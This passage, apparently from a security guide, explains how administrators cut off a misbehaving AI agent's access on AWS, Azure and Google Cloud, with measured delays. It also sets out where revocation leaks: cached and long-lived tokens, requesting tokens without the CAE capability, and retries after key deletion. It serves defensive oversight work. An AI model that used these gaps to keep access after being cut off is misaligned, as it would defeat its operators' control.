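A deny on the resource is useful in its own right when one set of files matters more than anything else the agent can reach. The administrator could protect the invoices with this policy on their storage bucket, the S3 container that holds them:

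```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "s3:*",
    "Resource": [
      "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices",
      "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
    ],
    "Condition": {
      "ArnEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/invoice-agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The principal is "everyone", but the condition limits the deny to sessions of the invoice agent's role. Both resource lines are necessary because the first covers actions on the bucket itself, such as listing its contents, and the second covers the files. AWS's sample policy for this purpose includes only the bucket, so an administrator who copied it without adding the second line would leave the agent able to delete files.

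A deny in a bucket's resource policy blocks the agent from that bucket and leaves the rest of its access intact. The administrator has to repeat the deny for each resource, in the console of the service that hosts it, and some services don't support resource policies. But the deny works even against a role from another company's account, which the administrator can't edit.

### Blocking a role from above the account

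A service control policy (SCP) can deny permissions to the agent's role from outside the account where the agent works. It restricts every user and role in the account, including administrators and the root user. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* states that a user can't perform an action that an SCP blocks, even with a policy that allows everything. This makes an SCP the strongest of these controls against an agent that may be able to edit permissions in its own account.

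The SCP resembles the bucket policy. It denies all actions on all resources and uses `aws:PrincipalArn` to name the role. One SCP can list several roles in different accounts, so it can also cover a second role that the agent has reached through role chaining. An example from AWS adds an `aws:TokenIssueTime` condition so that people can assume the roles again after the cut-off. When an agent is the problem, the administrator should leave that condition out so that the SCP blocks the roles until somebody removes it.

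SCPs have several exceptions. The most important is that they don't apply to users or roles in the management account, from which a company runs its AWS organisation. A company that runs an agent there has to attach the deny to each role individually, as AWS also advises for employees' roles. SCPs do apply to delegated administrator accounts, even though these help manage the organisation.

An SCP also has no effect on principals from outside the organisation. If the invoice bucket's policy admits an agent from a supplier's account, the company has to change that policy or ask the supplier to stop the agent. A few tasks are also exempt from SCPs, including using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small jobs for pay. An agent that can hire people there could go on spending the company's money.

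Almost none of these measures affect service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act in a customer's account. SCPs don't apply to them, nobody can edit their trust policies, and the revoke button doesn't work on them. A company is unlikely to run its own agent under such a role, but an agent may have started work that an AWS service carries out under one.

A hastily written SCP can do a lot of damage. AWS strongly recommends testing a policy on a few accounts before attaching it to the whole organisation. Removing the default FullAWSAccess policy without a replacement makes every action in every member account fail, including the responders' own. Switching SCPs off is a bad way to undo a mistaken block, because it detaches every SCP in the organisation and AWS doesn't restore them when the feature is switched on again.

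### Roles that belong to Identity Center

IAM Identity Center is the AWS service that employees use to sign in to a company's accounts. An administrator defines a permission set, such as "developer", and Identity Center creates a matching role in each account. An agent on a developer's laptop may use one of these roles through a session that the developer opened.

Nobody can edit these roles in IAM, so the administrator can't attach AWSDenyAll or use the revoke button. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends preparing an SCP in advance. It denies everything to one user, but in place of the user's identifier it has a dummy value that matches nobody:

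```
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "identitystore:userId": "Add user ID here"
  }
}
```

In an incident, the administrator replaces the dummy value with the developer's user ID. The developer and the agent then lose access in every account the SCP covers, whichever permission set they use. AWS prefers this condition to the more common `aws:userid` because changing a username or email address can alter `aws:userid`. According to AWS's *Revoke access for deleted users*, a company without such an SCP can add the deny statement to its permission sets instead. Even a company with the SCP has to do this for the management account, since SCPs don't apply there.

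The deny stops the immediate harm, but several more steps have to follow in order. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* has the administrator remove the user's permission sets and group memberships next. Disabling the user isn't enough, because a user with an open session in the sign-in portal can keep assuming new roles. AWS's *Revoke user access*, a newer version of the procedure, adds a step to remove any roles the user received through account access manager.

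If the company uses an outside identity provider, the administrator then disables the user there. Next, the administrator deletes the user's portal session and then disables the user in Identity Center. An administrator who disables the user in Identity Center before deleting the session can't end the session from the console without enabling the user again.

The deny must stay in place for at least 12 hours. By then every role session the user had opened will have expired. If the administrator removes the deny after six hours, an agent that still has a 12-hour session can resume work without signing in again.

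### How quickly a change takes effect

All these measures except deactivating a key change a policy, and AWS doesn't specify exactly how long a policy change takes to take effect. It warns that updates might take "a few minutes", while its 2023 post on querying IAM puts the delay at "several seconds or longer". *Troubleshoot IAM* gives no figure but notes that caching can lengthen the delay, because a cache may keep an old answer until it times out. The 30-second margin on the revoke button suggests that AWS expects most changes to take effect within that time, but AWS doesn't guarantee it.

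The published measurement is for deleting access keys. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, by Joe Leon of the security company Aikido, mentions in passing that the researcher Eduard Agavriloae found that AWS keys kept working for about four seconds after deletion. Deleting a key affects authentication, so the result doesn't show how long a deny policy takes to reach the servers that authorise requests. Leon doesn't report how many times Agavriloae ran the test, in which regions, or whether four seconds was the typical delay or the longest. In Leon's own repeated trials on Google's keys, the delay varied widely, so a single figure for AWS may not be representative.

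A four-second delay can be enough to defeat a revocation. During that time, Agavriloae's deleted keys could still create new credentials, which keep working after the old key stops. This is another reason to attach a deny policy to the user as well as deactivating or deleting the key.

An agent that makes 5 calls a second would make 20 more calls in four seconds, 150 in 30 seconds and 900 in three minutes. For planning, "a few minutes" is the safest of these figures. It is vague, but it comes from AWS and covers policy changes, which most of these measures rely on.

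According to AWS, a new policy is visible in IAM immediately, so seeing it in the console doesn't confirm that it has taken effect. A run of refused requests from the agent's own session in every region where it works is better evidence. If the agent has stopped making requests, the administrator can't tell from its inactivity whether the deny policy has taken effect.

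## Revocation on Microsoft Entra and Azure

Microsoft Entra issues an agent's tokens, and Azure's role assignments determine what the holder of a token may do to storage, virtual machines and other Azure resources. A change in Entra normally affects only the next token the agent requests, while a change to role assignments also affects requests the agent makes with a token it already has.

Suppose the company had built its invoice agent on Azure. The agent keeps the invoices in Azure Storage and emails suppliers through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to a company's Microsoft 365 and Entra data. It runs under its own service principal and uses a secret to request tokens. (Microsoft also offers Entra Agent ID, a type of identity made for agents.) Each token is for one service, so the agent holds one for Storage and another for Graph. The agent's role assignments control its access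 to Storage but not to Graph. Its permission to send email was granted to its application in Entra, so an administrator who deleted all its role assignments would stop it from deleting invoices but not from emailing suppliers.

### Four ways to cut off a service principal

| Measure | Requests for new tokens | Tokens the agent already has |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the service principal | Entra refuses them | Work until they expire, except at Graph if CAE applies |
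| Remove its secrets and certificates | Entra refuses them | Work until they expire |
| Block it with Conditional Access | Entra refuses them | Work until they expire, except at Graph if CAE applies |
| Delete its role assignment | Entra still grants them | Azure refuses the actions the role allowed, usually within 10 minutes |

Existing tokens usually keep working after the first three measures because services check them without contacting Entra. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE) can make services reject tokens they had been accepting, but it covers few of the services an agent uses.

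In the earlier example of a token issued at 20:00 and a block at 20:05, an agent that makes 5 calls a second could make between 16,500 and 25,500 more calls before its 60- to 90-minute token expires. If the administrator also removes the role assignment at 20:05, Azure should refuse the agent's deletions by 20:15, after at most 3,000 more calls.

Removing a secret is less reliable than disabling the service principal, because an application can have several secrets and certificates, and the administrator has to remove all of them. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) warns that automated access can continue for a time if a response plan only changes a secret. Deleting the service principal is harder to undo than disabling it, and leaves its role assignments in Azure's records, labeled "Identity not found".

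According to Microsoft, a company needs a Workload Identities Premium licence to create or change a Conditional Access policy for service principals. These policies cover only single-tenant applications, which a company registers in its own Entra directory for its own use. An outside supplier's agent often runs as a multi-tenant application, which many companies share, so Conditional Access can't block it. The company can still disable the service principal that represents the supplier's application in its own directory.

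A Conditional Access block can fail without any obvious error if the policy targets a group or is left in report-only mode. Entra doesn't enforce a policy assigned to a group on the service principals in that group, so the policy has to name the service principal directly. The administrator also has to switch the policy on, because report-only mode records what the policy would have blocked but lets the agent continue.

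### Deleting a role assignment

After a role assignment is deleted, its permissions can remain in effect for up to 10 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC*. This happens because Azure Resource Manager, the service that handles management requests, sometimes caches data to improve performance. An older answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site gave a limit of 30 minutes, so any plan that relies on the 10-minute figure should be tested.

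Microsoft suggests signing out and back in, or refreshing the access token, to make a permission change take effect sooner. This helps a user who is waiting for new access, but a responder can't force an agent to do either, and an agent has no reason to replace a token that still works.

The delay can be much longer if the company assigned the role at the level of a management group, a container for several Azure subscriptions. Azure may take several hours to apply a change at that level for built-in roles that cover the data inside resources, such as the files in a storage account. This is longer than an ordinary token lasts, so the administrator should also disable the service principal. The agent then loses access within 90 minutes, even if the role change has not taken effect. Assigning the role on the storage account avoids the longer delay.

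After an administrator deletes a role assignment, the PowerShell command that lists one principal's assignments can still show it for about 10 minutes, because PowerShell keeps its own cache. The administrator may wrongly conclude that the deletion failed. Microsoft's workaround is to list every assignment in the subscription and filter the output.

If the agent holds the last Owner role on a subscription, Azure blocks deletion of that role assignment by default. A Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra, can override this. An agent can become the only owner if the other owners leave and nobody replaces them, though few companies would set this up on purpose.

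The administrator can let the agent read invoices but not delete them by replacing its role with a narrower one or adding a condition to the existing assignment. Azure can take up to 5 minutes to enforce a new condition, according to the Azure China edition of Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure role assignment conditions*. The condition also has to cover every action that can produce the result it is meant to restrict. In Microsoft's example, a role allows a program to create files through two actions, and a condition on only one leaves the other unrestricted.

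### Agents with a managed identity

Many programs on Azure use a managed identity, a special form of service principal whose credentials Azure creates and renews. It serves much the same purpose as the role on the invoice agent's virtual machine in AWS. Developers don't have to store a secret, which removes a common source of leaks. But an administrator has fewer ways to cut the agent off, because there is no secret to remove and neither Conditional Access nor CAE covers managed identities.

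The services behind managed identities also keep a cache for each resource for around 24 hours, so Microsoft warns that changes to a managed identity's group or role membership may not take effect for several hours. If a change took six hours, an agent making 5 calls a second could make 108,000 calls in that time.

The cause Microsoft describes is group membership stored in cached tokens. Suppose a company gives a group called "invoice tools" access to the storage account and adds the agent's managed identity to the group. If the administrator removes the agent from the group during an incident, the agent keeps receiving a cached token that lists its old membership. Deleting the group's role assignment should work faster, because Azure looks up role assignments at each request, but the deletion also cuts off every other member of the group.

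An assignment made directly to the managed identity should fall under the 10-minute limit for the same reason, though Microsoft's phrase "group or role membership" leaves some doubt. A company that expects to revoke an agent's access quickly should assign roles directly to the agent's identity and measure the delay in advance. It should not rely on disabling or deleting the identity, because the agent may already have a cached token.

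### How CAE ends a token early

CAE is Microsoft's version of the event-push design, in which the issuer notifies services of a change. It starts with the agent's software. When the software requests a token, it adds this statement to declare a capability called `cp1`:

```
{"access_token": {"xms_cc": {"values": ["cp1"]}}}
```

The declaration means the software can handle a claims challenge, a refusal that requires it to request a new token from Entra. If the service supports CAE, Entra includes the same `xms_cc` value in the token it issues.

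Suppose the invoice agent gets such a token for Graph at 14:00, and the administrator disables its service principal at 14:20. Entra sends the event to Graph. Once it arrives, Graph responds to the agent's next request with a 401 ("Unauthorized") error and a claims challenge, although the token has not expired. The agent's software discards the token and requests another from Entra, which refuses because the service principal is disabled.

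Software that declares `cp1` but can't process the challenge may keep sending the revoked token. This is inconvenient for a legitimate program but does no harm during containment, because Graph still rejects the requests.

The declaration is voluntary, and a program that omits it gets an ordinary token. This weakens CAE against an agent that can run its own code and read its own secret, because the agent could request a token without `cp1`, perhaps by copying an older code sample. Insinuator describes tests by the security researcher Fabian Bader in which Graph also rejected tokens without `cp1` before they expired in some cases, including after an administrator deleted or disabled a user. Bader ran only one series of measurements, so an administrator shouldn't depend on this behaviour.

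### What CAE covers for an agent

Microsoft designed CAE for people, and its support for workload identities, the identities of programs, is much narrower. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* sets these limits:

- Graph is the only service that takes part.
- The service principal must belong to a line-of-business application, one that a company builds or registers for its own use.
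- Only three events end a token: somebody disables the service principal, somebody deletes it, or Entra ID Protection, Microsoft's risk detection service, rates it as high risk.
- Managed identities are excluded.

Graph can also enforce Conditional Access policies based on location or risk while a token is still valid. For the invoice agent, CAE could stop the emails soon after an administrator disables the service principal, but it wouldn't affect the Storage token. Removing a secret or deleting a role assignment doesn't trigger CAE, because neither is one of the three events.

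An administrator can deliberately trigger the third event by running `Confirm-MgRiskyServicePrincipalCompromised`, which marks the service principal as compromised. CAE then revokes its access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* describes a Microsoft post of 26 August 2026 on this method. Blocking new tokens requires a Conditional Access policy that refuses risky service principals. Without that policy, the agent may request another token and continue, much as an AWS agent can start a new session after its older sessions are revoked. Disabling the service principal both ends the Graph token and blocks new ones.

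The limits for workload identities have changed little. An earlier version of Microsoft's page, which labelled the feature a preview, had the same restrictions to Graph and to one kind of application, and also excluded managed identities. Microsoft has since dropped the preview label, and Collab365 Spaces' summary of the August 2026 guidance still describes support for single-tenant applications and Graph.

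CAE has expanded faster for people. Wong (2025), in *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps*, announced support in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software development teams. Microsoft's *MC1454234* (2026) announced support for interactive user sign-ins to Dataverse, a business database, from 17 August 2026. This expansion may benefit agents that act on a person's behalf, but it doesn't benefit those with their own service principals.

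Revoking access is also complicated when an agent acts for a person. In *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, Graslie points out from Microsoft's documentation that CAE doesn't support guest accounts, which people from outside the company use. Changes to Conditional Access policies or group membership can take up to a day to reach the services. Graslie therefore argues that waiting for a policy change isn't really a containment control, and recommends revoking the user's sessions explicitly. This also interrupts the person, who has to sign in again.

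### ERNW's tests of coverage

ERNW's white paper *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (August 2026) tested how many Microsoft services support CAE and how fast they react. ERNW summarised the paper on its blog in September.

For the coverage test, ERNW signed in through five Microsoft applications, including Microsoft Office and Azure's command-line tool, that have access to many services. A script then requested a token for each Microsoft service on a public list, declaring `cp1` every time. It obtained tokens for 780 services. ERNW couldn't read 40 of the tokens because they were encrypted. Of the other 740, only 33 (about 4.5 per cent) contained the `xms_cc` value.

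Azure Resource Manager, Azure Key Vault (which stores passwords and encryption keys) and Azure Storage showed no sign of support. An agent with cloud permissions can do the most damage through these services. It can delete virtual machines and databases with Resource Manager, read other programs' secrets with Key Vault, and delete the invoices with Storage.

The percentage is less informative than it seems because the list counts each minor internal service the same as Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Programs can also reach data from several other services through Graph, and they lose that access when Graph rejects their tokens. ERNW inferred support from the contents of a token and confirmed it by revoking access at only four services.

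Even when a service supports CAE, a program that calls it might not use CAE. ERNW watched the traffic of the Entra administration website and found that one of its components requested an ordinary token for Graph, which supports CAE. If Microsoft's own software sometimes omits the declaration, an agent's software may omit it too. The sign-in logs for service principals have a field that shows whether Entra issued a CAE token, so an administrator can check before an incident.

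### How fast the services reacted

ERNW then timed revocation at the four services that Microsoft's documentation names: Graph, Exchange Online, SharePoint Online (file sharing) and Teams (chat and meetings). A script obtained a CAE token for a test user and tried it every 10 seconds. Meanwhile a researcher triggered one of eight events, such as disabling the user's account, and measured the time until the service first refused the token. ERNW ran each combination of event and service three times, which makes 96 measurements. The ranges for five of the events, in minutes and seconds, were:

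| Event | Graph | Exchange | SharePoint | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator deletes the account | 0:10–0:20 | 0:40–1:30 | 0:10–0:30 | 0:20–1:30 |
| Administrator disables the account | 0:20–2:00 | 1:50–5:10 | 0:10–0:30 | 0:20 |
| Administrator revokes all refresh tokens | 0:50–5:00 | 2:50–5:00 | 0:20–0:30 | 0:10–0:20 |
| Entra rates the user as high risk | 2:40–5:00 | 2:50–5:20 | 2:20–3:30 | 2:10–2:40 |
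| User leaves the permitted network | 0:00 | 0:00 | 0:00 | 0:00 |

(A refresh token is a longer-lasting credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens.)

SharePoint and Teams mostly reacted within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took about 5 minutes, and Graph varied between a few seconds and 5 minutes, sometimes for the same event. Many results were close to 5 minutes, which suggests a fixed interval somewhere in Microsoft's systems, but ERNW couldn't observe the messages between Entra and the services.

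Three runs are too few to establish a typical delay, let alone a maximum, and Insinuator describes the figures as directional. When Microsoft first announced CAE, it warned that an event might take up to 15 minutes to arrive. That figure is safer for planning than 5 minutes, which was usually the upper end in ERNW's runs.

ERNW's method also tends to understate the revocation window. The script stopped timing at the first refusal, but ERNW found that a service sometimes accepted requests after that, probably because several servers handle its requests and don't all receive the event at the same time.

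The instant result for network location is less useful for agents. It applied to a policy already in place when the user changed networks. Such a policy works well against a thief who copies an agent's token and uses it elsewhere, but a misbehaving agent normally sends requests from its usual address, which the policy permits.

All eight events concerned users. If an agent acts on a person's behalf with CAE tokens, the timings apply to it fairly directly, because the services receive the user's token and the administrator revokes the user's access. For an agent with its own service principal, only the Graph results are relevant, and they are a rough guide because ERNW didn't disable or delete a service principal. Collab365 Spaces reports that Graph access can end "within minutes" after either action, but it is summarizing Microsoft's guidance, not reporting a measurement.

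ERNW incidentally found that when a user already had a high-risk rating, a second high-risk event didn't revoke the token even after 20 minutes. If service principals behave the same way, marking one as compromised a second time may have no effect. Restoring access can also be slow. After ERNW enabled a disabled account again, Entra issued new tokens immediately, but the services refused them for at least 15 minutes. An agent disabled by mistake may therefore remain unable to work for some time after an administrator enables it again.

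### Tokens that last for more than a day

A CAE token can be valid for up to 28 hours, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for an ordinary one. *What changed on this day* (2025), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, gives a default range of 20 to 28 hours. In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 services issued CAE tokens, with lifetimes between about 21 and 27 hours. The seven included Graph, at 24 hours, and Exchange. SharePoint tokens had the ordinary lifetime.

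Microsoft argues that events and policies now end access when necessary, so the longer lifetime makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture". A program that renews its token once a day is less exposed to an Entra outage than one that renews every hour. Graslie supports Microsoft's argument for the services and events that CAE covers, arguing that an administrator can end a long-lived token early but has to wait for an ordinary one to expire.

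ERNW argues that a feature meant to limit the use of stolen tokens shouldn't make them last longer. The long lifetime would be acceptable if every relevant event led to immediate revocation, but too few events trigger revocation, which can take minutes. For instance, removing a user's role isn't on Microsoft's list of events. A thief whose actions trigger no event could use a stolen token for 28 hours instead of 90 minutes.

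Both positions depend on how often a revocation fails to reach the service. When the administrator acts, an ordinary token that lasts 75 minutes has 37.5 minutes left on average, and a 28-hour token has 14 hours, or 840 minutes. If CAE takes 5 minutes when it works and fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the average exposure in minutes with the long token is:

```
(1 - p) x 5 + p x 840 = 5 + 835p
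```

This is less than 37.5 only if *p* is below about 3.9 per cent, so the long token is the better choice only if at least 96 in 100 revocations work. CAE may well achieve that when an administrator disables a user's account. There is less reason to be confident that it does so for agents, and one independent observation suggests caution.

In *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, Michev tested Graph Explorer, a Microsoft tool for trying out Graph requests, by obtaining a continuous access evaluation (CAE) token and then deleting the tool's service principal. Microsoft lists this deletion as an event that ends a token, but requests to Graph continued to succeed for up to 24 hours after Entra issued the token. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) dates the post to May 2024.

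The result doesn't show that CAE fails for the agents it is supposed to cover, because Graph Explorer is Microsoft's own application rather than a company's line-of-business application, and the token came from a user's sign-in. Michev also tried to request a CAE token with an application's own credentials, as an independent agent would, and couldn't get one. Microsoft may have fixed both problems since, but ERNW's tests don't show whether it has, because they involved only user events. A company can check by disabling a test application that calls Graph and recording when its last request succeeds.

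Michev's finding is more directly relevant to an agent that employees sign in to and that acts with their permissions. After an administrator deletes the agent's service principal, tokens that Entra had already issued for individual employees could keep working for most of a day. Michev's remedy is to revoke the sessions of every user, or of every user known to have used the application. The second option requires a record of those users, and Entra may no longer list who granted the application access after the deletion. The administrator should therefore export that list before deleting the service principal, or disable the service principal instead.

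Companies can keep CAE without the long token lifetime by setting any sign-in frequency, which controls how often a user has to sign in again, in a Conditional Access policy. CAE tokens then last the usual 60 to 90 minutes. An event can still end a token early, and if the event fails, the token expires within 90 minutes. Entra's separate token lifetime policy can't shorten these tokens because Microsoft ignores it for CAE sessions.

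Sign-in frequency applies to users, so it suits agents that act for a person. For service principals, Microsoft documents a Conditional Access policy that disables CAE for selected workload identities, but this also removes early revocation. Before choosing, the administrator can check the expiry time in one of the agent's Graph tokens. If the token lasts about an hour, CAE can only shorten the agent's access, so there is no reason to disable it.

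## Revocation on Google Cloud

Google Cloud rejects the tokens of a disabled service account, whereas on Azure an agent's token can keep working for an hour or more after an administrator disables its identity. According to Google Cloud's guide to compromised credentials, nobody can revoke a service account's access token after Google issues it. The token still lasts up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the company has extended the limit. Until it expires, the administrator can only block the account or take away its permissions.

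Suppose the company had built its invoice agent on Google Cloud. The agent runs on a virtual machine, which supplies it with access tokens for a service account. The invoices are in Cloud Storage, Google's file storage. To read the scanned text, the agent calls Gemini, Google's AI model, with an API key, a string it sends with each request without first exchanging it for a token.

| Measure | Requests for new tokens | Tokens the agent already has | Delay |
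|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a role from an allow policy | Google still grants them | Google refuses the actions the role allowed | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Add a deny policy | Google still grants them | Google refuses the actions the policy lists | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Set a principal access boundary | Google still grants them | Google refuses access to resources outside the boundary | No published figure |
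| Disable the service account | Google refuses them | Google rejects them until somebody enables the account again | "Immediately", with no figure |
| Delete a service account key | Google refuses requests made with that key | Work until they expire | About 5 seconds in a test by Leon |
| Remove the agent from a group | Google still grants them | Google refuses the actions the group's roles allowed | Typically several minutes, potentially hours |
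| Delete an API key | No tokens involved | No tokens involved | About 8 to 23 minutes in tests by Leon |

The delays for policies and groups come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, which gives no figures for the other measures.

### Removing a role or adding a deny

An allow policy lists who has which roles on a resource. Google checks permissions at every request, so removing the agent's storage role from the policy also affects tokens the agent already has. Google says the change can take "7 minutes or longer" to take effect and gives no upper limit. An agent making 5 calls a second would make 2,100 more calls in 7 minutes.

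Removing a role takes away only one grant. A project inherits the allow policies of the folder and organisation above it, so an agent that has the same role at a higher level keeps its access. A deny policy overrides every such grant. This one would stop the deletions and leave the agent able to read invoices:

```
{
  "displayName": "Stop invoice deletions",
  "rules": [
    {
      "denyRule": {
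        "deniedPrincipals": [
          "principal://iam.googleapis.com/projects/-/serviceAccounts/invoice-agent@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
        ],
        "deniedPermissions": [
          "storage.googleapis.com/objects.delete"
        ]
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The administrator has to decide which permissions to list in a deny policy. Since January 2024, a deny policy can also cover groups of permissions for certain services, according to Google Cloud's *IAM release notes*, so there is less to list. Google's incident guide recommends a deny policy for investigations because it blocks sensitive actions without deleting the service account.

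Adding a deny policy requires the Deny Admin role on the whole organisation, which the person on call for one project may not have. Disabling a service account requires only the Service Account Admin role on the project that contains it. A company that plans to rely on deny policies should check in advance who can create them at night or on weekends.

### Setting a principal access boundary

A principal access boundary policy lists the projects, folders or organisations that a principal is eligible to access. Google refuses requests for anything outside the list, whatever roles the principal has. Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* suggests using boundaries to keep service accounts within certain projects. The administrator binds the policy to a set of principals, such as every service account in a project, and can add a condition so that the policy applies only to the invoice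 agent.

During an incident, the administrator could bind the agent to a boundary that lists only an empty project. This works if the agent has no other boundary. If it does, the new boundary may change nothing, because a principal can access any resource that at least one of its boundaries lists. For example, if the company has already given all its service accounts a boundary that covers the whole organisation, the agent can still reach the invoices.

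After the new boundary takes effect, the administrator can fix this by adding a condition that exempts the agent from the old one. An agent with no boundary is eligible to access every resource in Google Cloud, so exempting it too early could widen its access.

A boundary also blocks only the permissions its enforcement version supports. Google periodically releases versions that cover more permissions, but a policy with a fixed version keeps its old coverage until somebody updates it. An agent can use an unsupported permission on any resource where it has a role that grants it, even outside the boundary.

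Google denies a request if an error prevents it from evaluating a boundary, but a server that hasn't yet received a new boundary still allows requests that the boundary would block. Google also doesn't publish how long new boundaries take to reach its servers, so boundaries are more useful for limiting an agent before it starts work than for stopping one.

### Disabling the service account

If an agent has its own service account, disabling that account is the simplest way to revoke the agent's access. Google Cloud's *Method* page for the disable command describes the effect as immediate. Google rejects the account's existing access tokens and refuses requests for new ones.

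Google doesn't specify how many seconds "immediately" means. A Python sample in Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service accounts* waits five seconds after the command to make sure the change has applied, then reads the account's status. As on AWS, this check confirms only that the record has changed, so the administrator still needs to look for refused requests in the logs.

Disabling the account also cuts off every other program that uses it. The damage is greatest with the default account for Google's virtual machines, because all the machines that run under it lose access to the project's resources. In that case, a deny policy on invoice deletions would be less disruptive, though it would also apply to every program on the account.

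Enabling the account again makes Google accept its unexpired tokens. If the agent received a token at 14:00 and the account was off from 14:10 to 14:40, that token works again from 14:40 until 15:00. Google therefore advises waiting at least 60 minutes after disabling the account before enabling it again, or longer if the company has extended its token lifetimes.

Like the cut-off for old sessions on AWS, the wait protects against a stolen token but not against an agent whose virtual machine can supply new tokens. The company has to correct or stop the agent before enabling the account.

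Deleting the account also blocks its tokens but is harder to undo. Google recommends disabling an account first and watching for unintended consequences for at least 24 hours before deleting it.

### Deleting a service account key

An agent that runs outside Google Cloud may sign in with a service account key, a file containing a private key that the agent's software uses to obtain access tokens. Deleting the key doesn't revoke short-lived credentials already issued from it, according to Google Cloud's *Method* page for key deletion.

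If the agent obtained a 60-minute token one minute before the deletion, it could make 17,700 more calls at 5 a second. With a 12-hour token, it could make almost 216,000. When Leon deleted service account keys, the change spread in about 5 seconds, but an agent could still use a token it already had. The administrator should disable the service account as well. For the invoice agent, deleting keys would have no effect because its tokens come from its virtual machine.

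Google Cloud can automatically disable a service account key that it finds exposed. This limits the damage from a leak, but an agent can misuse a key that has never left the company.

### Tokens from users and outside identity providers

An agent that works through a person's account is easier to cut off than one that uses a service account, because Google can revoke the person's tokens. An administrator who has a token can revoke it by sending it to Google's revocation endpoint. Revoking a refresh token also revokes the access tokens that came from it, and revoking an access token also revokes its refresh token. The administrator can also withdraw the person's authorisation for Google's command-line tool, which then asks for a new sign-in. The `gcloud auth revoke` command revokes a user's credentials but can't invalidate a service account's access tokens.

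An agent on another cloud may use workload identity federation, in which Google's Security Token Service exchanges an outside credential for a Google token. Passing (2023), in *All access tokens aren't created equal*, notes that nobody can revoke these federated tokens, which last up to an hour. According to Google Cloud, running `gcloud auth revoke` for them prints a warning and only removes the credential from the local machine. An agent or thief with another copy can keep using it.

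The administrator therefore has to stop new exchanges and block the active tokens, for example with a deny policy. The outside identity provider also has to revoke the credential behind them. Passing explains that programs often use a federated token only to obtain a second token for a service account, because some Google services don't accept federated tokens directly. Disabling that service account blocks the second token.

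### Why a group is a poor emergency switch

Companies often give roles to a group and add agents to it. This is convenient because one change to the group's roles applies to every member, and a new agent gets those roles by joining. Removing an agent from the group looks like an equally convenient way to stop it.

By Google's figures, removing an agent from a group can be too slow to rely on during an incident. A membership change typically takes several minutes to take effect and can take hours or longer, and removing a principal generally takes longer than adding one. Changes to nested groups (groups inside other groups) are slower still. If a removal took three hours, an agent making 5 calls a second could make 54,000 calls, compared with 600 during a typical two-minute policy change.

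An administrator can instead leave the agent in the group and name it in a deny policy. The policy overrides the group's roles for that agent without affecting the other members. The administrator can remove the agent from the group once the delay no longer matters.

Some companies might prefer to prepare a deny policy for a "blocked agents" group in advance. A responder could then stop an agent by adding it to the group, without needing permission to edit policies. Adding a member takes effect faster than removing one, but it could still take hours. Naming the agent in a policy is the better first step for anyone with permission to do so.

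### API keys and IAM

The measures described so far could stop the invoice agent from deleting files, but the agent could still call Gemini with its API key. Google's *Manage API keys* explains that a standard API key associates a request with a project for billing and quotas but doesn't identify a principal. Without a principal, IAM can't check whether the caller has permission. Removing roles, adding deny rules and disabling the service account therefore have no effect on requests that rely on the key.

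An agent may also have API keys that it was never given. Google Cloud warns that a user with a role such as Viewer can see a project's API keys, and advises rotating or deleting unrestricted keys when a user's access ends. An administrator should do the same after revoking the access of an agent that had such a role.

### Aikido's test of deleted keys

Leon's main experiment on deleted Google API keys consisted of ten trials over two days in 2026. In each trial, Aikido created a key, deleted it and then sent 3 to 5 requests a second until no request had succeeded for several minutes.

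Deleted Google API keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a minimum of nearly 8 and a maximum of nearly 23. Only some requests succeeded during that time, because some of Google's servers rejected the key within seconds while others continued to accept it. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5 per cent in another. Leon told The Register that over 90 per cent succeeded in some minutes and under 1 per cent in others (Johnson, 2026, *Threat hunters find Google API keys still usable 23 minutes after deletion*).

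Even a low success rate leaves a lot of access for software that retries. If each request has an independent chance *s* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* requests succeeds is:

```
1 - (1 - s)^n
```

With *s* at 5 per cent and 5 requests a second, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once within 12 seconds. Real requests may not be independent, because Google might keep sending an agent's requests to the same servers. Still, many programs retry failed requests automatically, so an agent could keep its access even if the model never decides to get around the deletion.

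Aikido also ran five trials from virtual machines in three Google Cloud regions: the eastern United States, western Europe and southeast Asia. The machines used the same key and sent requests simultaneously after it was deleted. In the first minute of one trial, 82 per cent of requests from the US machine succeeded, compared with 60 per cent from Europe and 32 per cent from Asia. Across the full window, the median success rate was about 49 per cent for the US and Europe and 22 per cent for Asia. Without access to Google's internal systems, Leon couldn't explain the difference, but he noted that a machine in Singapore doesn't necessarily talk to servers in Singapore.

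The first ten trials came from one home internet connection on the US East Coast, which limits how far the figures apply elsewhere. Leon kept the request rate low to avoid burdening Google's systems, and notes that a faster test might have found a longer window. A spot check a few weeks later was meant to rule out a temporary network fault.

The delay was similar for keys to other services, such as Maps and the BigQuery data warehouse. A newer type of Gemini key, which starts with "AQ.", stopped working about a minute after deletion. Leon doesn't report how many trials produced that figure or the 5-second result for service account keys.

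### Google's reply and the evidence so far

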